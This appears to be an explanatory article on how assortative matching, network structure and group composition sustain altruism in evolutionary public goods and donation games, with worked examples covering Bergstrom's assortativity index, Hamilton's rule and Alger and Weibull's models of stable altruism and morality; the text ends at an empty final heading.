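# How assortative matching and network structure sustain altruism in public goods games

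## Why contributing to a public good is hard to sustain

Assortative matching is the tendency of individuals to interact with others like themselves more often than they would by chance. In evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population according to how much they benefit the individuals who adopt them, it is one of the main explanations for the survival of altruism. Altruists, who give something up to help others, can persist if most of their help goes to other altruists. Networks can have a similar effect, because individuals who interact only with a few neighbours may end up surrounded by others like themselves. Two small games illustrate the problem that both ideas address.

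### Two games

The donation game has two players. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, and a defector does neither. Two cooperators get b − c each, and two defectors get 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets b and the cooperator gets −c. Hauert and McAvoy (2024) point out in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* that a player who switches from cooperating to defecting saves exactly c whatever the partner does. Defecting is therefore always better for the individual, even though both players would be better off if both cooperated.

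The linear public goods game extends the problem to a group of n players. Each player may pay c into a common pot or keep the money. The pot is multiplied by r and shared equally among all n players, whether they paid or not. Players who pay are contributors, whom most of the literature also calls cooperators, and those who do not are free-riders, or defectors. If m players contribute, each free-rider gets mrc/n and each contributor gets mrc/n − c.

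A contribution of c adds rc to the pot, but only rc/n returns to the contributor, for a net cost of c(1 − r/n). *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) notes that a player who stops contributing gains exactly this amount, whatever the others do. A player therefore earns more by free-riding whenever r is less than n. Yet if everyone contributes, each player gains (r − 1)c, which is positive when r exceeds 1. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains that the dilemma disappears when r is outside this range, because contributions bring the group no gain if r is below 1, and a player always earns more by contributing if r is above n.

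In a public goods game with five players, a multiplication factor of 3 and a contribution cost of 1 (n = 5, r = 3, c = 1), each unit contributed becomes 3 units shared equally among the players, so the contributor gets back 0.6.

| Contributors among the other four | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
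| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

A player in a group of five earns 0.4 more by free-riding than by contributing, however many of the others contribute. If all five contribute, each gets 2. If one stops, that player's payoff rises to 2.4, the other four drop to 1.4, and the group's total falls from 10 to 8. The free-rider gains only 0.4 by stopping but ends up 1 ahead of each contributor. Some arguments about altruism depend on which of these two differences one considers.

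Hauert and McAvoy observe that one round of the public goods game is equivalent to each player playing a donation game with each of the n − 1 others. In the example, a contributor gives each of the four others 0.6 at a net cost of 0.4, or 0.1 per recipient. The five-player game is therefore equivalent to a set of donation games with a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1. This equivalence can fail on a network, where members of the same group may not be directly linked.

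### Evolution by payoff

None of this requires players to reason. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary game theory in the 1970s by treating a game's payoffs as reproductive success. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) interpret the resulting process in two ways. In the genetic interpretation, individuals inherit their strategies, and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring, who replace other individuals. In the cultural interpretation, strategies spread by imitation. From time to time a player compares payoffs with another player, and the better the other has done, the more likely the player is to copy their strategy. Copying may be noisy, so players sometimes adopt a strategy that was doing worse.

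For a very large population both readings can lead to the replicator equation. In words, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the average payoff of the population as a whole. Let x be the share of contributors, P their average payoff and F the average payoff of free-riders. The population average is xP + (1 − x)F, and subtracting it from P leaves (1 − x)(P − F). The equation for contributors is therefore

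dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P − F).

The sign of P − F determines the direction of change, while the factor x(1 − x) affects only the speed. This factor is zero when either type is absent, since nobody can inherit or copy a strategy that no one plays. According to Traulsen and Hauert, the equation follows if individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, or if they imitate behaviour with a higher payoff with a probability proportional to the expected gain.

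P and F depend on who meets whom. The usual starting point is a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In the donation game both types then meet a cooperator with probability x, so cooperators earn bx − c and defectors earn bx. The equation reduces to dx/dt = −cx(1 − x), which does not contain b. Defectors receive as much of the benefit on average as the cooperators who create it, so increasing the benefit does not help cooperators catch up. *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) reports a numerical solution in which cooperators die out even though they start as 95% of the population.

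The public goods game goes the same way, and Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, have a helpful way of seeing why. They split each player's payoff into the part that comes from the player's own act and the part that comes from the acts of others. A contributor's own act brings in rc/n − c, and a free-rider's brings in nothing. Every contributor among the other players adds rc/n. In groups that form at random, contributors and free-riders alike find (n − 1)x contributors among their companions on average, so what they receive from others is equal and cancels out. Only the effect of one's own act remains:

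dx/dt = −c(1 − r/n)x(1 − x).

When r is less than n, the right-hand side is negative for every mixed population. When r equals n, neither type has an advantage, and when r is greater than n, contributors take over, as *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) also finds.

In the five-player example, the equation becomes dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x). When contributors make up 95% of the population (x = 0.95), they earn 1.88 on average and free-riders earn 2.28. From there, contributors fall to half the population after about 7.4 units of time and to 1% after about 19. The population's average payoff is 2x, so it falls from 1.9 towards zero over the same period, even though the better-paid strategy is spreading.

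Cooperators in the donation game fall slightly further behind defectors in a small population than in a large one. A cooperator cannot be its own partner, so among N individuals it has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has. Its payoff is therefore lower than a defector's by c + b/(N − 1), instead of the c it would be in a very large population. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, calculate that cooperators in a well-mixed population of N would need a ratio of b to c of 1 − N, which is negative, so no positive benefit is enough.

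The linear game is a hard case for contributors, and probably an unusual one. Hauert and McAvoy argue that returns in nature are rarely linear, and that an extra contributor may add more than the one before (economies of scale) or less (diminishing returns). Suppose that in the five-player game the factor r rises in equal steps from 2 for a lone contributor to 4 when all five contribute. By their formula, a well-mixed population that starts with more than three quarters contributors now moves to full contribution, while one that starts below that share still ends up with none. Strong enough diminishing returns let contributors and non-contributors coexist. Random mixing therefore eliminates contribution in linear games with r below n, which most of the theory and most laboratory experiments use, but not in every public goods game.

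### Altruism as an effect on payoffs

Contributors in these models are altruists in a technical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines a behaviour as altruistic when it increases other organisms' expected number of offspring and reduces that of the organism performing it. Intentions don't matter, so a sterile worker ant that spends its life tending the queen's young is an extreme altruist, though it presumably intends nothing. In models where people copy one another, money or some other measure of success replaces offspring, and someone who contributes out of habit or vanity is as much an altruist as someone who contributes out of kindness.

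The phrase "at a cost" is ambiguous, however. An act may lower the actor's own payoff, which the biologist D. S. Wilson called strong altruism. Or it may raise the actor's payoff but raise the payoffs of others by more, so that the actor loses only relative to them. Wilson called this weak altruism. In the encyclopedia's example, an act gives the actor 10 extra offspring and each partner 20. In the linear public goods game, contributing is strongly altruistic when r < n and weakly altruistic when r > n. With five players and r = 3, a player who contributes one unit loses 0.4. With r = 6, the contributor gets back 1.2 for each unit contributed, a net gain of 0.2, but every free-rider in the group is still one unit better off than the contributor.

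Many biologists think that weak altruism should hardly count as altruism, since it can spread in groups that form at random. Wilson replied that free-riders do better than weak altruists within every mixed group, so weak altruism can spread only because groups with more altruists do better than other groups. Fletcher and Doebeli show that the distinction between weak and strong altruism is less fundamental than the labels or the random-group result suggest. Suppose every group of five contains exactly one contributor, with r = 6 and c = 1. Each contributor earns 0.2 and each free-rider earns 1.2, so contributors decline even though each gets back more than it puts in. Hauert and McAvoy reach a similar result for a group that includes the entire population. Contributors decline there even if r exceeds the number of players, because everyone receives an equal share of the same pot and each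 contributor therefore earns c less than a free-rider.

In both cases, it matters who each type interacts with. When r is below n, contributors can spread only if they interact with more contributors, on average, than free-riders do. The assortativity index measures this difference for players who meet in pairs.

### Neighbours, and two uses of information

One way to help contributors meet other contributors more often is to restrict who meets whom. A graph represents these restrictions with a point for each player and lines that join some of the points. Players joined by a line are neighbours, and a player's degree, k, is their number of neighbours. A graph is regular if every player has the same degree. For example, k is 2 on a circle where each player interacts with one person on either side, and 4 on a square grid where each player interacts with the four adjacent sites. *Evolutionary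 dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) treats the well-mixed population as the special case in which all N players are joined to each other, so k is N − 1.

On a sparser graph, contributors can form clusters in which they mostly benefit one another. *Public goods games* (Hauert, 2005) reports that this lets them persist at values of the multiplication factor r that would eliminate them under random mixing. It also reports that they still vanish when r is too small, and that larger groups require a larger r.

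The links in a graph can represent more than one relation. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Campigotto (2021), in *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, separate the interaction structure, which determines who is matched with whom, from the reference group, the people whose payoffs a player observes and compares with their own. Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, likewise use one network for who plays with whom and another for who can observe and imitate whom. In most two-player models on graphs, the two sets of neighbours are the same. In group games they often differ, and according to *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, a player usually has fewer people to imitate than to interact with.

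Imitation by payoff takes information. A player has to see what somebody else did and how well it paid, and Wang and colleagues show that the common rules differ a good deal in how much they require. Under one rule a player ignores their own result and compares the strategies and payoffs of all their neighbours; under another the player needs only their own result and that of one neighbour. Most models supply whatever the rule calls for at no charge. (The genetic reading escapes the issue, because births and deaths do the sorting without anyone observing anything.)

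A player choosing partners needs to know how a prospective partner behaves, preferably before dealing with them, but does not need to know what the partner earns. Assortment does not always depend on knowing how others behave. Animals that help whoever lives nearby will often be helping relatives, which tend to carry the same helping trait, without recognising them as such. People who pick their partners do need this information, and it can be expensive to get. *Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a firm that has to call a job candidate's references. In the paper's experiment, people cooperated less when they had to pay for information about others' actions.

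A person can know how well others are doing without knowing how a possible partner will behave, or the reverse. A farmer may see which neighbour's field yields most and copy the method, but have no say in who the neighbours are. An employer may learn from references that a candidate is reliable without knowing what the candidate earned. Many of the models in which contributors survive give players at least one of these kinds of information for free. What changes when neither is free, so that players see only the payoffs of those they deal with and must either guess how a possible partner will behave or give up some of their payoff to find out?

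## Assortment: how often contributors meet contributors

How much players need to know about one another depends partly on how much sorting contributors need in order to survive. The economist Ted Bergstrom found a simple way to measure that sorting. Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, considered a population of fixed cooperators and defectors who meet in pairs, and defined an index of assortativity for their encounters. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, write the index as a cooperator's probability of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's probability of meeting one:

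a = p(C|C) − p(C|D).

In a large well-mixed population, a is 0. If each type meets only itself, a is 1. A negative value means that defectors meet cooperators more often than cooperators meet each other.

In the donation game, a cooperator's average payoff is b·p(C|C) − c and a defector's is b·p(C|D). The difference between the two is ab − c, so cooperators do better when

ab > c.

The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(ab − c). A larger b now helps cooperators, unlike under random mixing, because they receive more of the benefit than defectors do. If b is 3 and c is 1, cooperators spread when a is above 1/3.

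When every player has exactly one partner, the index and the share of cooperators together determine who meets whom. The number of mixed pairs is the same whether one counts them from the cooperators' side or the defectors' side, so x(1 − p(C|C)) = (1 − x)p(C|D). Combining this with the definition of a gives

p(C|C) = a + (1 − a)x and p(C|D) = (1 − a)x.

These are also the probabilities in the two-pool process, a standard model in which a player meets someone of the same type with probability a and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If a is 0.4 and cooperators make up 20% of the population, a cooperator meets another cooperator 52% of the time and a defector meets a cooperator 12% of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn 0.56 on average and defectors 0.36. If cooperators make up only 1%, the payoffs fall to 0.218 and 0.018, but the gap is still 0.2, so cooperators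 can spread even when they are very rare.

That conclusion assumes that a player in the two-pool process meets its own type with a probability of at least a. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that this applies even if nobody else of that type exists, in which case it can't literally be true.

### The condition for a public good

A similar calculation works for the public goods game. Suppose that each of a contributor's n − 1 companions is more likely to be a contributor, by a, than each of a free-rider's companions. Contributors then have (n − 1)a more contributors around them on average, each of whom is worth rc/n. A contributor's own payment also returns rc/n, at a cost of c. Contributors do better if (rc/n)(n − 1)a + rc/n exceeds c, or

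(r/n)(1 + (n − 1)a) > 1.

With five players and r = 3, this becomes 0.6(1 + 4a) > 1, so a must exceed 1/6. The equivalent donation games, with a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1, give the same threshold. The average number of contributors among a player's four companions must therefore be higher for contributors than for free-riders by more than two-thirds of a person.

Suppose half the population contributes. If a is 0.25, contributors have on average 2.5 contributors among their four companions and free-riders have 1.5, so contributors earn 1.1 and free-riders earn 0.9. If a is 0.1, contributors have 2.2 and free-riders have 1.8, so contributors earn 0.92 and free-riders earn 1.08.

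Larger groups need more assortment if r stays the same. With r = 3, the threshold rises from 1/6 for five players to about 0.26 for ten, and approaches 1/3 in very large groups. A contributor in a large group gets back almost nothing from its own contribution and has to rely on what others contribute. The formula also covers the case where weak altruism failed, in which each group contains exactly one contributor. In that case, a = −1/(n − 1) and the left-hand side is 0, so no value of r is large enough.

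### Hamilton's rule, with and without relatives

Biologists had a condition of this form decades before Bergstrom's index. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how a gene for costly help can spread if the help goes to relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. Parental care is the obvious case, but Hamilton saw little special about parents and offspring apart from how closely related they are, and full siblings are just as close. Hamilton's rule states that such help spreads if Rb > c, where R is the relatedness between the helper and the recipient. (Biologists usually write r, which in public goods games stands for the multiplication factor.)

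Siblings show why relatedness can serve as the index. Suppose parents pair up at random and each child copies the strategy of one parent at random. Half the time, two siblings copy the same parent and so play the same strategy. The rest of the time they copy two unrelated adults, so their strategies are no more similar than those of strangers. This is the two-pool process with a = 1/2, so helping a sibling spreads if b is more than twice c. In a linear public goods game among five such siblings, r only has to exceed 5/3, compared with 5 among strangers.

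In *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, Iyer and Killingback (2020) obtained the same inequality from the two-pool process without assuming that anyone is related. They also simulated 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. Cooperators took over when the index was above c/b and died out when it was below, as the equation predicts.

In a public goods game, the value of R depends on whether it counts the share of the pot that a contributor gets back from its own contribution. Fletcher and Doebeli count this share, which makes R equal to (1 + (n − 1)a)/n. In the five-player example, R must then exceed 1/3, which is the same amount of assortment as a exceeding 1/6. Comparing one model's R with another's a without checking whether R includes this share would therefore be a mistake.

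Kinship is only one source of assortment. *Greenbeard* genes, which give their carriers a recognisable mark and make them help others with the same mark, could in principle produce assortment among strangers. *The inclusive fitness controversy* includes them among the cases that the general form of Hamilton's rule covers. Fletcher and Doebeli imagine bacteria in which either of two genes can switch on production of a shared enzyme. Carriers of one gene could flourish on enzyme from carriers of the other, without ever helping a copy of their own gene. A gene's success in this example depends on how much help its carriers receive, whoever provides it.

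### Where players are and whom they choose

Izquierdo and colleagues distinguish two sources of assortment, following the geneticists Ilan Eshel and Luca Cavalli-Sforza. Structural assortment arises when players with different strategies find themselves in different surroundings. This happens when offspring settle near their parents, or when people copy their neighbours and then interact with them. Selective assortment arises when players choose among several possible partners. Only selective assortment requires players to observe others' strategies or a reliable sign of them. The two can operate together, as when people choose partners among colleagues in a workplace that already attracts a certain type of person.

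The two-pool process, which Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza interpreted as structural, has a constant index. Their model of selective assortment does not. Each player draws k candidates at random and picks one of its own type if there is one. A cooperator fails to find another cooperator with probability (1 − x)^k, and a defector ends up with a cooperator only if all k candidates are cooperators, which has probability x^k. The index is therefore

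a = 1 − (1 − x)^k − x^k.

| Share of cooperators | Two-pool process with a = 0.4 | Choice from 2 candidates | Choice from 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 99% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators who choose from two candidates die out if they start below about 21% of the population. If they start above that share, they settle at about 79%, alongside defectors. With ten candidates, the two figures are about 4% and 96%. Izquierdo and colleagues show that no sample size makes full cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone defector among cooperators can only meet cooperators and earns more than they do.

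The model is a little odd as an account of the donation game, since defectors also search for their own type even though they would do better with a cooperator. But the index also depends on x under other ways of choosing. In *Models of Assortative Matching*, Bergstrom (2012) contrasts a model that corresponds closely to Sewall Wright's F-statistic, a measure of inbreeding, with one in which people meet at random but are more likely to pair up with their own type. Suppose that all encounters between players of the same type lead to a match, but only half of mixed encounters do. Counting matches, the index is 1/3 when cooperators are half the population and about 0.015 when they are 1%. This kind of choice can sustain cooperators who are already common, but it does little for the first few.

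### The composition of groups

Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, show what assortment amounts to when players interact in groups. They divide a population into groups of n, whose members play the donation game with one another. Let m be the average number of altruists per group and V the variance of that number. Altruists increase after one round if

[nV/(m(n − m)) − 1]/(n − 1) > c/b.

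The left-hand side equals Bergstrom's index for players who meet at random within their group. It rises with V, so altruists need to be unevenly distributed across groups. The index is 1 if altruists and selfish players live in separate groups, and 0 if a large population forms groups at random. Random groups differ in their share of altruists, but only enough to offset an altruist's inability to be its own partner. In a finite population of N that regroups at random every round, the index is −1/(N − 1), and altruists always decline.

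Cooper and Wallace also consider groups in which every possible number of altruists is equally common. The index is then 1/3 whatever the group size, so altruists increase if b is more than 3c. In the five-player public goods game with r = 3, contributors then have an average of 2.67 contributors among their companions, and free-riders have 1.33. Contributors earn 1.2 on average and free-riders 0.8, even though free-riders earn one unit more than contributors in every mixed group. Cooper and Wallace conclude that altruism would spread through the entire population. That seems too strong, because groups can be distributed this evenly only when altruists are half the population. The calculation shows that altruists increase at that point, but whether they keep increasing depends on how groups form as their share changes.

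For a linear good, the index is all one needs to know about the groups, because each extra contributor adds the same amount and so only the average number of contributors matters. Jensen and Rigos (2018), in *Evolutionary Games and Matching Rules*, study the general case, in which a matching rule determines how often each possible group composition occurs. A strategy's success then depends on the frequencies of all the group types. The effect can be large for an all-or-nothing good. Suppose nine contributors and nine free-riders form six groups of three in one of two ways.

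| Contributors in the group | Groups under arrangement A | Groups under arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

The index is 1/3 in both arrangements. Suppose contributing costs 1, and each member of a group receives 2 if all three contribute and nothing otherwise. Under arrangement A, six of the nine contributors are in full groups, so contributors earn 1/3 on average. Under B, only three are in full groups, so contributors lose 1/3 on average. Free-riders earn 0 in both. Contributors would therefore spread under A and decline under B, even though the index, the game and the number of contributors are the same.

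Jensen and Rigos prove that for any payoffs, some matching rule leads to the highest possible average fitness. Their proof leaves open whether any natural or social process would produce that rule.

Nonlinear public goods can also make altruism easier to sustain. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) models groups that play a public goods game repeatedly, with altruists deciding whether to cooperate in each round based on earlier outcomes. In this model, altruism can spread even when it starts out rare and relatedness within groups is only modest. The paper partly attributes the common belief that altruism needs tiny groups and very little migration to the literature's emphasis on linear games.

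### Altruists in isolated groups

Cooper and Wallace identify two ways altruism can survive in a population divided into groups. Either the groups form assortatively, or they form at random and then stay apart for several generations. They simulated the second, usually starting with half the population altruistic. Within each mixed group, the share of selfish players rose, but groups with more altruists grew faster. After some generations, everyone returned to a common pool and formed new random groups.

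The timing of this reshuffle was critical. Altruistic groups needed enough time to grow and make up for the altruists' losses within them, but if the reshuffle came too late, selfish players had taken over inside those groups. With groups of four and b three times c, altruists recovered their initial share only if isolation lasted between five and ten generations. Smaller groups and a higher ratio of b to c widened this range. In simulations with 100 groups, isolation for eight generations and a 1% mutation rate, altruists settled into a cycle between about 65% and 81% of the population. Altruism survived in these simulations even though mutation kept all-altruist groups from lasting, contrary to some biologists' argument that group selection requires such groups.

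Isolation works by creating assortment, even though nobody sorts the groups by type. Members of an isolated group descend from a few founders, so they increasingly interact with players who have inherited the same strategy. In Cooper and Wallace's equations, with groups of four, b = 3, c = 1, no mutation and a payoff of 1 from other sources, the index starts at 0 and rises to about 0.30 after one generation and 0.46 after two. Altruists fall from 50% to 37.5% and then to about 36%, and begin to recover once the index has passed 1/3.

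### Whether assortment explains cooperation

Results like this underlie Iyer and Killingback's broad claim that kin selection, direct reciprocity (helping those who have helped you), indirect reciprocity (helping those with a good reputation), networks and group structure all work by making individuals of the same type interact more often than they would by chance. *Using Social Network Methods to Test for Assortment of Prosociality* similarly holds that any successful model of cooperation has some feature that does this. Reciprocity fits the claim only if one counts who helps whom as well as who meets whom. A player who stops helping defectors may still meet them, but it gives its help mainly to other helpers.

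The claim that contributors need assortment to succeed is true for unconditional contributors in a linear game with r below n, since each gets back less from their own contribution than they put in. It is less convincing as a claim about every route to cooperation. For instance, if punishment makes free-riding less profitable than contributing, contributors can succeed under random mixing.

The more serious objection is that assortment restates the result without explaining it. The condition ab > c comes from comparing two average payoffs, so saying that contributors spread because a was high enough amounts to saying that they spread because they earned more. It doesn't explain why they met each other. Fletcher and Doebeli accept much of this. They regard assortment as the fundamental requirement for altruism, but think the real problem is to identify the biological mechanisms that produce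 it.

Biologists have had a similar argument over Hamilton's rule. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* traces much of it to two definitions of costs and benefits. The first defines them as the changes in payoffs that would result if an individual switched from defecting to cooperating. Under this definition, the rule is said to hold only when the effect of switching does not depend on what others do, as in the donation game. The second estimates costs and benefits by regression, fitting a straight line to how individuals' payoffs vary with their own behaviour and that of their companions, and under this definition the rule is said to hold always.

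The six groups of three show the drawback of that generality. Regression estimates the cost of contributing as 0.2 under arrangement A and 0.6 under B, although every contributor gives up 1 in both. The estimated benefit from each contributing companion is 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B. With these figures the rule correctly gives growth under A and decline under B, but only because the estimated cost and benefit also reflect the differences between the groups. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, found a similar mismatch in a simple model, where the regression cost differed from the cost that a hypothetical experiment would measure.

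The dispute continues. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes a family of nested rules, each suited to a different way that fitness can depend on others' behaviour. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend the established theory and argue that the problems recent critics report come from misunderstanding.

Iyer and Killingback reply to the charge of emptiness that a result about assortment should carry over to many mechanisms at once. For example, earlier work on networks found that cooperators took over in the donation game when b/c exceeded k − 1, where k is the average number of neighbours. Comparing this with ab > c suggests that the network acts like an assortment index, a, of 1/(k − 1). They then applied this value to the snowdrift game, in which two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift both benefit if either clears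 it and split the work if both help. Full cooperation there requires a > c/2b, so on a network it should require b/c > (k − 1)/2. The network results for the snowdrift game were consistent with this, and a similar calculation worked for a coordination game.

The reply is somewhat convincing, because a restatement of who earned more in one game could not have been used to predict the threshold in another. But the network results already existed, so this is a weaker test than a prediction made in advance. The method also assumes that a network produces about the same index whichever game people play on it. It may not, because the clusters that create the assortment form during the game, as players copy whoever is doing well.

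## How much altruism assortative matching can sustain

In the models so far, contributors give the same amount whoever their partner is. People usually adjust what they give to what they expect from the other person, so the trait that spreads may be a disposition to help rather than a fixed act. In *Public Goods Games, Altruism, and Evolution*, Alger (2010) found that when players meet in pairs to produce a public good, the stable degree of altruism is strictly smaller than the assortativity index. Under random matching, the stable degree is negative, so players will give up some of their own payoff to make their partner worse off.

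The method, called the indirect evolutionary approach, goes back to Güth and Yaari in 1992. Players maximize their utility, which may include a concern for others. Evolution, however, depends only on the resulting material payoffs, so a generous person's enjoyment of giving does not help generosity spread.

### A public good for two

If one player contributes g and the other contributes h, the first player's material payoff is B(g + h) − C(g). The benefit B rises with the total contribution at a decreasing rate, while the cost C rises with the player's own contribution at an increasing rate. Each player maximises their own material payoff plus w times their partner's. The weight w is the player's degree of altruism, which is zero for a selfish player and negative for a spiteful one.

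In Alger's model, the two players know each other's weights. They settle on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of contributions in which neither player could raise their own utility by giving a different amount. Since an extra unit benefits both players but costs only the giver, a player with weight w gives up to the point where

C′(g) = (1 + w)B′(g + h),

where C′ is the cost of a small extra unit and B′ is its benefit to each player.

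Suppose two players each get a benefit of 12z − z²/2 when their contributions total z, and giving g costs the giver g². Their combined payoff is highest when each gives 4 and earns 48.

| First player's w | Second player's w | Contributions | Material payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 and 3 | 45 and 45 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 and 2.67 | 41.8 and 50.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.6 and 3.6 | 47.5 and 47.5 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 2.4 and 3.2 | 45.8 and 41.3 |

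The working-paper version, Alger (2009), describes two opposing effects that both appear here: the less altruistic player in a pair does better than their partner, but more altruistic pairs do better than less altruistic ones.

The altruist in the second row contributes 4 instead of 3. This would lower its payoff by 1.5 if the selfish partner still gave 3. But the partner knows that the altruist will give more and cuts its own contribution to 2.67, so the altruist ends up 3.2 worse off than a selfish player would have been.

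The spiteful player in the last row benefits from the same reaction. Its partner can see that its spite is real and that it will give little, so the partner makes up part of the shortfall and the spiteful player earns 0.8 more than a selfish one. A selfish player could not get this by threatening to give 2.4. The partner would not believe the threat, because a selfish player whose partner gives 3.2 does best by giving about 2.9.

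### When a degree of altruism is stable

Suppose everyone in a large population has the same weight w, and a few newcomers appear with a different weight, w′. Residents almost always meet other residents. Newcomers meet each other with probability a, the assortativity index, and otherwise meet residents. Write v(w′, w) for the material payoff of a player with weight w′ whose partner has weight w. The residents' weight is evolutionarily stable if rare newcomers always earn less than residents do:

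v(w, w) > (1 − a)v(w′, w) + a·v(w′, w′).

To find the stable weight, consider newcomers who are slightly more altruistic than the residents, so that each gives one small unit more. Measure gains and losses in multiples of B′, the benefit of such a unit to each player. Residents with weight w already give until a unit costs them 1 + w and returns 1, so the extra unit costs a newcomer w on balance. The partner responds by giving s units less, which costs the newcomer another s. Against this, with probability a the partner is a newcomer too and also gives a unit more. That is worth 1 to the first newcomer, who can then give s less and save a further ws. Being slightly more altruistic neither helps nor hurts when w + s = a(1 + ws), or

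w = (a − s)/(1 − as).

If partners did not react, s would be 0 and the stable weight w would equal the index a. When partners give less in response to a player giving more, w is lower than a for any index below 1. Under random matching, a is 0 and w is −s, so the stable disposition is spiteful. Pure selfishness is stable only if a equals s, so even selfishness requires some assortment. In the example, a selfish player gives a third of a unit less for each extra unit from the partner, so selfishness is stable when the index is 1/3. Between siblings, with an index of 1/2, the stable weight is only 0.16.

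Alger also found that the stable degree of altruism rises with assortativity and depends on the details of the game. If the cost in the example is g²/2 instead of g², contributions are easier to adjust, and a selfish player gives half a unit less for each extra unit their partner gives. Siblings would then evolve to be selfish towards each other, with a stable weight of zero. If the cost is 4g², partners adjust much less, and the stable weight between siblings is 0.38.

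A weight that meets the balance condition is only a candidate for stability. At some candidates, small departures in either direction could raise a newcomer's payoff, so the second-order condition also matters. Alger (2010) corrected one of her own propositions on this point in *Corrigendum*. The weights given in the example satisfy the second-order condition.

Diminishing returns cause the cutback, because one player's contribution makes the other's less useful. Alger and Weibull, in *Evolutionary Stability, Cooperation, and Hamilton's Rule*, extended the analysis to other pairwise games in which players know each other's inclinations. If one player's effort makes the other's more useful, as when two people have to lift something together, an altruist draws more effort from its partner and the stable weight is above the index. The two are equal if each player's best choice does not depend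 on the other's, as would be the case in the two-player public good if the benefit were linear. Hamilton's rule, with relatedness as the weight on a relative's payoff, therefore describes the stable preference only when the players' best choices are independent.

### When preferences are private

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, assumed instead that players know how common each type is and how often the types meet, but not which type their own partner is. They also allowed any continuous preferences to compete, including altruism, spite, a dislike of inequality and a commitment to one particular act.

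The preferences that came out of this analysis were not altruistic in form. Let π(g, h) be the material payoff from giving g when the partner gives h. A player of the type Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* maximises

(1 − κ)π(g, h) + κπ(g, g).

The first term is the player's actual payoff. The second is the payoff the player would get if the partner took the same action, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. The weight κ is the degree of morality. A player with κ = 0 is selfish. A player with κ = 1 ignores what the partner is likely to do and chooses the action that would give the best payoff if both took it.

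Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable degree of morality, κ, equals the assortativity index, a. Suppose residents give g* and rare newcomers give g. A newcomer meets a resident with probability 1 − a and another newcomer with probability a, so it earns (1 − a)π(g, g*) + aπ(g, g) on average. A resident with κ = a chooses its contribution to maximise this same expression. If g* is the only contribution that does so, newcomers who give any other amount earn less than residents.

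In the donation game, a player with κ = a cooperates when ab > c, which is also the condition for fixed cooperators to spread. In the two-player public good, a player with κ = a gives the amount g at which C′(g) = (1 + a)B′(2g). The table compares the two models in the numerical example, where selfish players give 3 but both players would do best if they gave 4.

| Assortativity index | Stable altruism, preferences known | Contribution | Stable morality, preferences private | Contribution |
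|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.27 | 2.54 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1/4 | −0.07 | 2.89 | 0.25 | 3.33 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 3.43 |
| 1/2 | 0.16 | 3.23 | 0.50 | 3.60 |
| 3/4 | 0.48 | 3.58 | 0.75 | 3.82 |

The larger contributions on the right come from privacy rather than morality. An altruist whose w equals κ gives the same amount as *homo moralis* in this game, because the two have the same first-order condition when both players give equally. If preferences are visible, a resident gives less to a generous newcomer and more to a spiteful one. If preferences are private, the resident cannot tell them apart and gives g* as usual, so the cutback s is zero and the stable weight is w = a.

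So knowledge about partners puts altruists at a disadvantage here, because players in both models cannot choose or refuse their partners and can use the knowledge only to adjust their own contributions. If players could choose their partners, altruists might use it to find one another.

The two models also predict different effects of incentives. With private preferences, a subsidy for contributing changes how much people give but not the stable degree of morality, as long as the matching process stays the same. With visible preferences, a change in costs also changes the stable degree of altruism, because it changes how strongly partners react. The working-paper version of *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) makes the general point that payoffs can affect which preferences are stable when players know each other's preferences.

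### Objections and replies

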